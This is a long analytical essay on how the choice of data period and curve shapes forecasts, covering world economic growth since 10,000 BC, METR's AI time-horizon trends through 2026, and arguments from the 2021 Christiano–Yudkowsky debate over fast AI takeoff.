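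Roodman checked for such errors by raising or lowering all the figures together, with the largest changes to the oldest ones. This moved his date only to 2043 or 2050. His result seems fairly safe against a bias that shifts every early estimate in the same direction, but the check doesn't cover errors that vary from date to date. Much of the early series also rests on assumptions. For example, the figure for 10,000 BC is four million people multiplied by \$400 each, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence.

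Garfinkel's second objection matters more for a forecast, because a single break can look like a hyperbola. Take an invented economy that matches Roodman's output figures for 10,000 BC, 1820 and 2019, with constant growth of 0.052% a year until 1820 and 2.3% a year afterwards. Growth is about 44 times as fast in the second era, and output at its midpoint is about 215 times as large. Fitting Roodman's growth formula to these two eras gives

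$$B = \frac{\ln 44}{\ln 215} \approx 0.7$$

Starting from output in 2019, this curve reaches infinity in about 2031, even though growth in the invented economy has been constant for two centuries.

Roodman replied in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether $B = 1$, the value some earlier work had found for population. Roodman thought the real question was whether $B$ is positive, because any positive value eventually sends output to infinity. He is right about the mathematics, but the invented economy also has a positive $B$, so a positive estimate can't distinguish steady acceleration from one large break.

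Growth may have shifted at several points. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found long periods in which productivity, the amount an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, rose by a constant amount each year. That yearly increase became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Three shifts in three centuries look more like a trend than one does, but they are little evidence about the thousands of years before.

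Archaeology offers some evidence that doesn't depend on guesses about output. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson cited excavations at a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that already had features of much later farming villages. He took this as support for his prediction that foraging gave way to farming gradually. The finding would fit hyperbolic growth just as well, so it counts mainly against a sudden farming revolution. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes accelerating growth as a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit to the data, but even that seems generous for the farming era alone.

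### The slowdown since the 1960s

Growth since the 1960s is much better measured than earlier growth, and it is the strongest evidence against extending the long-run curve. Scott Alexander's *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates. For most of history, the points fall close to a straight line that would reach a doubling time of zero in the early twenty-first century, but they depart from it around 1960.

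Alexander argues that the old acceleration depended on population. More people had more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. That loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. According to Roodman, the world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

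Slower population growth directly accounts for only part of the slowdown. If output grew by 6% in 1965 and population by about 2%, output per person grew by about 4%. Output now grows by 3.5% and population by 1%, so output per person grows by about 2.5%. Slower population growth accounts for 1 percentage point of the fall, and slower growth in output per person accounts for the other 1.5. Output per person may have grown more slowly partly because fewer researchers were being added, but the output figures alone can't show that.

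Vinding goes further, suggesting that the fastest growth we will ever see may already be behind us, because growth has never before stayed so far below an earlier peak for three doublings of output. The strength of this evidence depends on whether we measure history in years or in doublings. The years since 1965 are less than half of 1% of the time since 10,000 BC, but they contain 3 of the 15.5 doublings, or almost a fifth. Doublings seem the better unit for testing Roodman's curve, because the curve ties growth to the size of the economy rather than to the calendar.

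However, starting in 1965 makes a slowdown easy to find, because growth was at an exceptionally high peak that year. Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. We can't tell from half a century of data whether this one is permanent.

Some economists think that even constant percentage growth is too optimistic a description of recent productivity. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence that productivity rises by similar amounts each year rather than by similar percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. Percentage growth could then keep slowing without this being a sign of a problem.

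### Could AI labour restore the old feedback?

People who expect faster growth can accept the fertility explanation for the slowdown and still deny that the slowdown will last. If AI can do the work of researchers and other workers, a richer world can build more AI, and the supply of labour will again grow with output. A reviewer of *1960* on Less Wrong noted that AI systems can copy themselves, so human population growth might no longer be the main constraint.

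Roodman's example economy suggests that the slowdown has a second cause, which is that new technology becomes harder to produce as it advances. Suppose labour stays at one unit while capital, skills and technology grow as before, and labour, capital and skills count equally. Output then grows 3.2-fold in the first generation and 4.9-fold in the second, going from 1 to 3.2 to about 15.5. Growth is slower than when labour expands too, but it still speeds up, so fixed labour alone doesn't make it level off. AI labour would therefore have to grow fast enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of producing new technology, as well as replace the missing people.

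The economist William Nordhaus tested whether information technology was already pushing the economy towards such an acceleration. The answer depended mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, businesses and consumers will shift towards it as it gets cheaper, and it will make up a growing share of the economy. If people still need about as much of everything else, cheaper computing will mostly reduce their spending on it. Nordhaus also looked for early signs such as accelerating productivity. Together, the tests suggested that an economic singularity was not near.

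Nordhaus's data are fairly good evidence about computers that work alongside people, but weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job, because they predate today's systems and the ease of substitution might change. A test based on past substitution would probably give no warning if a machine suddenly became a close substitute for a scientist.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tackled the same problem by dividing production into tasks. They describe the tasks as *weak links*, because plentiful output from one task can't make up for a shortage in another. For instance, a hospital with unlimited scans still needs someone to operate. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is low when tasks can't easily replace each other. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

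$$Y = \left(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{Y_i}\right)^{-1}$$

where $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$, relative to today's, and $w_i$ is its share of production. Suppose AI provides unlimited output for tasks that make up half of production, and nothing else changes. Total output only doubles. If AI does this for 90% of production, output rises tenfold, and for 99%, a hundredfold. Only when AI covers every task does the limit disappear. Moving workers from the automated tasks to the remaining ones would help a lot. If workers had done all the tasks to begin with, automating half of them would raise output fourfold rather than twofold.

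The model also includes a feedback loop, in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If automation continues as it has across US private business, Jones and Tonetti find that growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, with most of the acceleration arriving once AI takes over the last weak links. The choice of historical record therefore matters even when both records are recent. The estimates are also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each year. They call this a "heroic measurement" and warn that their numbers may change.

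Critics mostly dispute the bottlenecks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% by then because automation will happen sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Economists can point to decades when computing power grew enormously but economic growth did not surge. AI optimists can reply that people still did the remaining tasks then, so the data contain no case in which the last bottlenecks disappeared.

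Despite the bottleneck results, Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) considers it distinctly possible that AI will speed up US growth, which has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones expects weak links to delay the acceleration, because he thinks AI must first take over the vast majority of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) likewise expects only a modest effect in the medium term. That is a reasonable default for the next decade if people remain necessary for many tasks, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who expects AI and robots to do nearly everything soon.

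### When to drop early or recent data

The farming era is good evidence that growth can remain extremely slow for thousands of years and then rise far above its earlier rate, but forecasters can't use it to predict when the next rise will come. The data for 1820 to 1965 show that such a rise can continue for generations. Growth since 1965 is the best guide to an economy in which people still do most of the research and have small families. The latest decade is a sensible baseline for the next few years.

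Poor measurement is a good reason to drop ancient data from an estimate of how steadily growth accelerated, but not to doubt that output grew much faster in the industrial era than in the farming era. Even if output in 1820 was 25% higher or lower than Roodman's figure, its average doubling time from then to 2019 was between 28 and 32 years, far shorter than anything plausible for the farming era.

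A change in how the economy works can also justify a later start. Roodman preferred to begin in 10,000 BC partly because the way ideas spread probably changed when people developed language, 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. This reason doesn't depend on how fast output grew before or after, so it gives him little room to pick the answer he wants. Someone who began in 1965 because growth looked steadier from then on would be choosing the period by its result.

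Leaving out recent data needs at least as strong a reason as leaving out early data, since recent data are more accurate and closer to the period being forecast. Roodman used only every tenth year after 1950 because he thought short-term ups and downs might disguise the long-run trend. His reason is plausible, but dropping the other years also raised his estimate of $B$ from 0.43 to 0.55. He reported both versions, as any forecaster should when thinning out the data favours one conclusion.

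A forecaster who excludes data from after the 1960s because population stopped growing with output is making a forecast that applies only if AI labour grows with output, improves fast enough to offset diminishing returns, and leaves few essential tasks to people. Until those conditions hold, the forecast should include the slower recent growth.

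## Choosing the period and the curve for AI capability since 2019

AI capability has a much shorter record than world output, but the start date matters just as much. METR's series of *time horizons* begins with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled person would take over each one. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

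$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

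### Three start dates and three forecasts

In January 2026, METR calculated how long horizons had taken to double, on average, since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024. The most capable model in the data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes. A useful milestone is 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, which is 31 times as long and would take 4.97 doublings to reach.

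| Models used | Doubling time | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 |

The starting value is also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which puts the milestone between October 2026 and April 2027 on the fastest trend, and between December 2027 and January 2029 on the slowest. The choice of period moves the date by nearly 18 months, more than the interval does on any one trend.

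A forecast can also change substantially while its doubling time stays the same. METR's original paper, from March 2025, extended the long-run trend and projected a horizon of 167 hours in 2030. Over the next nine months, as METR later noted, horizons grew about sixfold, compared with about 2.4 times if they had doubled every seven months. Restarting the seven-month trend from this higher level brings the 167-hour forecast forward to 2028.

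### The forecasts against later measurements

METR has since measured stronger models, so we can compare each trend with later results. The table projects the horizon along each trend from Opus 4.5 to the release dates of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | 6.9 hours | 14 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 7.9 hours | 24 hours |
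| Trend since 2024 | 9.4 hours | 49 hours |
| Measured | 12 hours | About 40 hours |

Opus 4.6 beat all three forecasts, but the result depends on a handful of tasks. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slowest trend. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning optimisation problems. Opus 4.6 averaged 97% on four of them, up from 25% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate.

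The starting value, 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, also needs a correction. It predates METR's finding in March 2026 that a penalty term in its statistical model had made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing the term lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If the true value was a full 20% lower, every forecast in the table would also drop by 20% and the 167-hour dates would be one to two months later, a small change compared with the effect of choosing a different period.

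By May 2026, the tasks were too short for the models. None took a person more than 30 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026, it published an expanded set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, Astra's horizon is much closer to the trend since 2024 than to the one since 2019. Doubling from 40 hours every 3.6 months would give a horizon of 167 hours in April 2027.

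So the short period has produced the most accurate forecast so far, though "about a work week" is a rounded figure, and METR obtained it using different tasks from those the forecasts were based on.

### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR can score most of its tasks automatically, and such tasks are the easiest for developers to train their models on. In its November update, METR also tested models on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

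Records from inside AI companies show much shorter horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Naam estimates that forecasts based on benchmarks give task lengths 33 to 41 times as long, and that the gap is growing.

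The level is certainly lower, but the evidence for slower growth is less clear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for two lengths of task.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. The task length they could complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. That is at least close to METR's long-run pace and may be well above it. Naam looks at the 80% success rate, where growth was slower. A forecaster should decide which success rate matters before choosing between these measures, because a company that can check the work cheaply may accept 35%, while one that can't may need 98%.

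### How the choice of tasks changes the trend

METR's January figures also show how much a trend can depend on the tasks used to measure it. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that took eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models.

| Models used | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
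| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The change cut the two recent doubling times by about a fifth without adding any new models, by widening the gap between the horizons at the start and end of the series. The horizon of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while that of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. A line through those two models gives a doubling time of 172 days on the old tasks and 151 days on the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

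METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are systematically too high, recent models look better than they are, and the speed-up in 2025 looks larger than it was. METR's own analysis suggests that noise of this kind could be inflating the best models' horizons substantially, although it could not rule out no effect.

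The same proportional increase in human time may not add the same difficulty for AI everywhere on the scale either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

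Models crossed the easy stretch at about the time of the 2024 speed-up. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past the easy stretch, to Opus 4.5, horizons doubled every 113 days. That is slower than the 88.6 days since 2024 but still much faster than 196.5 days, so the easy stretch can explain some of the speed-up but probably not most of it.

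### Testing for a trend break

Choosing 2024 as the start date assumes that the trend really changed then. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this on a different measure. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. Overlapping benchmarks let them place models on one scale even if the models never took the same test. The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

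To look for a break, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the capability of the best models at each date. The fit determined both slopes and the date where the lines met. They counted a change as an acceleration if the second slope was at least twice the first. The lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95, which is just below their threshold.

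Treating 1.95 as no acceleration and 2.0 as an acceleration would make little sense. A more serious problem is that the method often finds breaks that aren't there. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the method detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Letting the method search for the break date probably contributes to this, since a noisy series will usually have some date with rather different slopes before and after it.

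Suppose a forecaster starts with a 25% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method always detects a real doubling. After a positive result, the chance rises only to

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.38} \approx 47\%$$

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations. METR's series is the obvious other evidence. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion between their scale and METR's horizons, which turns each slope $s$ into a doubling time of $\ln 2/(3.69s)$ years. This gives about 195 days before April 2024 and 100 days after it, close to METR's 196.5 and 88.6. The agreement is partly expected because the conversion came from METR's data, but the change in slope came from other benchmarks.

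The date fits the usual explanation less well. Many people attribute the speed-up to *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The estimate may be a few months off, or ordinary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in May and June 2024, may have started the rise. Fixing the break at September 2024 because of o1-preview would avoid the search over dates and so lower the risk of a false alarm.

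### GPT-4 as a bad baseline

A forecaster can make the same speed-up look enormous by measuring the earlier pace from GPT-4, which was far ahead of other models when it appeared in March 2023. A year later, the best models were only slightly better. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, 1.67.

| Earlier pace measured from | Units per year | Later pace of 0.689 as a multiple |
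|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | 0.07 | 9.6 |
| Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| All leading models before the break | 0.35 | 1.95 |

Starting at GPT-4 makes progress appear to speed up ninefold after April 2024 because the period begins at a peak, as it does when someone measures the economic slowdown from 1965. On the scale of the published index, growth from GPT-4 to April 2024 was under 2 points a year, and Epoch AI puts the pace after that at about 15. Claude 2 is a poor starting point for the opposite reason. It trailed GPT-4 when it came out in July 2023, so part of the gain to Claude 3 Opus was Anthropic catching up.

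We can detect this problem by dropping the first model from the series and recalculating. If the multiple falls from nine to two, the first model accounted for most of the result. Fitting a line through many models is safer than drawing one between two models, though GPT-4 would still pull down a line that covers a short period.

### A second break in October 2025?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raised the possibility of a further break in the trend. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

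Whether the break shows up depends on which models the forecaster includes. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier period includes unreleased models too. Suppose an index rises by 12 points a year and unreleased models are always four months ahead of public ones. Comparing a public model with an unreleased one from a year later would show a gain of 16 points, a third more than the true pace, even though progress had not sped up.

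Naam accepts that Anthropic's progress accelerated but says that much of the acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Epoch AI's index, which covers all the leading companies, rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, close to Epoch's earlier estimate of 15.

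Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and Anthropic said the redacted material could have helped competitors. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster could reasonably treat the second break as a possibility to plan for, but not yet as a new baseline.

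### A sigmoid that levelled off too soon

The analysis so far has assumed exponential growth, with or without a break. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models from METR's original series, the latest from November 2025. The midpoint of their curve, where growth in minutes starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth.

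Ge and colleagues' sigmoid fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for the exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues say this comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR chose its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm of minutes. Predicting 190 minutes for a model with a horizon of 173 adds 289 to the total squared error, although it is only 10% out. Predicting 10 minutes for a model with a horizon of 5 adds just 25, although it is out by a factor of two. Measuring errors in minutes therefore rewards a close fit to the last few models and gives almost no weight to the first few years.

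The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the data used to fit them. An extra parameter almost always improves the fit to those data, whether or not it improves forecasts.

The model's ceiling is a better test. A sigmoid's value at its midpoint is half its ceiling. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. A midpoint in early June therefore implies a horizon of about 100 minutes at that point and a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

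Opus 4.5 came out five days after the latest model in the preprint's sample. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for it on the same tasks. That estimate alone wasn't decisive, since its 95% interval began at 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, or 7 hours on private tasks alone. The newer tasks tend to give higher values, but raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as they raised GPT-5's horizon, would bring it to only a little over 5 hours.

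Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. A series of such S-curves can look like steady exponential growth. If each new technology improves capability tenfold over two years and then stalls, capability grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year as long as another technology starts when the last one stalls.

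Ge and colleagues estimated that the underlying models had passed their midpoint in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, then levelled off. METR's November update shows no levelling off so far. They could fairly answer that their model allows for another breakthrough, but that makes the model hard to disprove unless they specify in advance what would count as a breakthrough.

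### Why the data can't choose the curve

METR doesn't fit a sigmoid because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data can lead to very different estimated ceilings. To illustrate how late the curves diverge, consider a hypothetical model whose horizon starts at 1 hour and initially doubles every four months.

| Time elapsed | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
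|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 hours | 7.9 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 years | 39 hours | 60 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 years | 84 hours | 339 hours | 512 hours |

METR's intervals have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction. With errors that large, the three curves would be impossible to tell apart after one year and nearly impossible after two. By the third year, the curve with the lowest ceiling would be easy to distinguish, but the other two would still differ by only a factor of 1.5.

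A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data up to December 2025 reached the same conclusion with real models. It compared four curves: an exponential, two that grow faster than an exponential, and one that levels off. It also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which varied widely. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

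All four curves described the past quite well. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between predicted chances and actual outcomes, were almost identical at about 0.067, while always guessing 50% would score 0.25. But their forecasts diverged sharply. The three that keep growing all eventually reached tasks of a month, while the one that levels off almost never did. One of METR's researchers suspected that data going back to 2019 would favour the exponential or something slightly faster, but adding those data barely separated the curves.

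The choice of curve must therefore rest on something besides the fit. One argument for growth faster than exponential is that an AI able to do everything people do would have an infinite time horizon, so doubling times must eventually get shorter. METR finds this argument good but says there is little data on how quickly they would shorten. In the AI Futures model, changing only the parameter for this rate can move the date of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

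### What a shorter period gains and loses

An estimate of growth from a short period reflects a real change quickly, but it is also more affected by noise. Suppose horizons doubled every 7 months for four years, then every 3.5 months for two years. Five leading models come out each year, and each measurement is typically off by half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon gives roughly these results.

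| Period used | Average estimate | Range containing 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All 6 years | 5.6 months | 5.3–5.8 months |
| Last 2 years | 3.5 months | 3.0–4.2 months |
| Last year | 3.5 months | 2.4–6.4 months |

The longest period gives the most precise estimate of the growth rate, but it averages two different rates, and its narrow uncertainty range reflects only measurement noise. Estimates from the last year alone are right on average, but a single one could easily be almost as slow as the old trend. If models come out at a steady rate, halving the period makes the estimated growth rate nearly three times as uncertain.

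In this example, two years is clearly the best choice, but only because we know when the change happened. Since a forecaster using real data doesn't know that, it is safer, as with world output, to start at a change with a cause outside the series, such as a new training method, and to report results for start dates six months earlier and later.

A recent forecast was far too low because it was based on too long a period. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. The earlier forecast, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, had a median time horizon for such tasks of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra reached an estimated 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, but even the bottom of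 its outer range of 8 minutes to an hour is above the forecast for 2028.

### Is the pace since 2024 temporary?

Even if progress sped up in 2024, it may slow down again if the cause is something companies can do only once. The main candidate is the scaling of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer trains it on the attempts that succeed. Companies first used a small share of their computing power for this, then raised that share quickly. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of training compute, a company can increase it fiftyfold by shifting compute from other training. Once it uses half, shifting compute can only double it, and further growth requires buying more chips.

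Ord has suggested another one-off cause, which is that companies let models use far more computing power on each question. This *inference scaling* raises the cost of every answer, so it can't grow much faster than the chip supply for long. Under either explanation, horizons would go back to doubling about every seven months, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

A slowdown wouldn't undo the earlier gains. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months multiplies the horizon by about 116, while two years of doubling every 7 months multiplies it by about 11. The horizon would therefore remain roughly ten times as long as the old trend predicts, even if its doubling time then returned to 7 months.

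OpenAI's data give this view some support. In November 2026, the company published figures on how well its models predict text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If so, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning. We would expect this if a one-off shift had produced the fast pace.

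The best reply comes from the same figures, which show pretraining improving again with GPT-5.3 and making a large leap by GPT-6.2. A second source of progress may therefore have taken over just as the first was due to fade. Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text, and the older models split text into different units, which can change the scores.

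Astra's very large improvement without written reasoning counts against the inference explanation, because a model that has to answer at once can't benefit from a longer chain of thought. Reinforcement learning could still have contributed to the improvement, so it is only weak evidence against the first explanation.

METR's measurements so far show no slowdown. The 3.6-month doubling time in the November update is close to the pace since 2024, though some people had expected growth to be easing by then. But it is too early to rule out a slowdown. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the long-run trend would reach about 145 hours a year later, and doubling every 3.6 months would reach about 400. If each forecast could be off by a factor of two either way, their ranges would still overlap. After two years, the forecasts would be roughly 525 and 4,100 hours, far enough apart to tell which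 was right, provided that METR can find tasks long enough for the measurement.

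## Deciding whether a new mechanism sets the record aside

The count of past jumps reflects what drove past technologies, and none of those technologies did nearly all of the research behind its successor. People who expect a fast takeoff can therefore accept every figure in the count and still deny that it applies to AI. This is their main reply to the charge that they hand-pick fast cases, because an argument from how AI research works doesn't depend on those cases.

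The kitchen planner could argue the same way. If the next kitchen will arrive fully assembled on a lorry, the builder's record of late kitchens may be of little use to the planner. But if an electrician still has to wire it up, and waiting for electricians caused most of the past delays, the record matters as much as before. The planner needs to know which steps of the old process are replaced by delivering the kitchen assembled.

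### What the argument assumes

The argument that self-improving AI will cause a fast takeoff has at least five premises, and history is a better test of some than of others.

| Premise | Past evidence that bears on it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do nearly all AI research | Company records of which research tasks AI already does | Whether the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first |
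| Extra researchers speed up progress even with a fixed number of chips | Progress in years when staff and computing power grew at different rates | What happens with a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips |
| Each round of improvement more than pays for the next | Past gains in software efficiency, compared with the research behind them | Whether the same returns continue |
| Each round is short | How long companies take to train and deploy models | How much of that time AI can save |
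| The gains continue for many doublings | How far other technologies improved before levelling off | Where the ceiling is for AI software |

Someone who rejects the count of past jumps therefore still needs a lot of historical evidence. The third premise depends mostly on how much improvement past research produced, and researchers have data on that. The first premise has the least precedent in the historical record.

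### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two then argued in an online chat. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is largely about whether the usual pattern of technological progress should be the starting point for AI.

Christiano based his case on investment. If many people are trying to build something valuable, and a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as useful, someone will probably build the worse version first. The leading projects in a well-funded field have already made the easy improvements, so one of them rarely finds a giant improvement that all the others missed. He estimated spending on AI research at about \$10 billion a year and expected it to be something more like trillions before takeoff.

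Christiano thought AlphaGo fitted this view. Individual programmers had set the standard in computer Go until a large laboratory took an interest, and a field can improve abruptly when its funding rises sharply. Even so, he thought the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, he suggested looking at a graph of chess engine quality over time, but admitted that he didn't know in much detail what had happened in Go.

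Yudkowsky replied that people can always find a smooth history once they know how things turned out. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 aeroplane, but he said these weren't just slower versions of it. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain one. AlphaGo used mostly existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. In each case, the technology changed gradually but the result changed abruptly. He made the same point about business, saying he knew of no earlier company that had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and 10% of its market value.

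Yudkowsky took Christiano to believe that inventors like the Wright brothers could surprise everyone only because their industry was tiny and their invention was worth almost nothing at first. AI has far more money and people than flight had in 1903, which supports Christiano's view. But people in a well-funded field can still neglect some approaches. Yudkowsky imagined someone putting a billion dollars into an odd approach before anyone else had invested a hundred million in it.

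In another conversation with Yudkowsky and Christiano, the AI safety researcher Rob Bensinger argued that the usual impact of innovations shouldn't count for much. A powerful algorithm for general reasoning is either within reach or it isn't, however modest most inventions are. That's true, but a forecaster who doesn't know which is the case still has to choose a probability, and past inventions are one of the few sources of evidence. Another participant saw nothing in AI comparable to the entirely new physics behind nuclear weapons, which was a reason to expect a jump before anyone had built a bomb.

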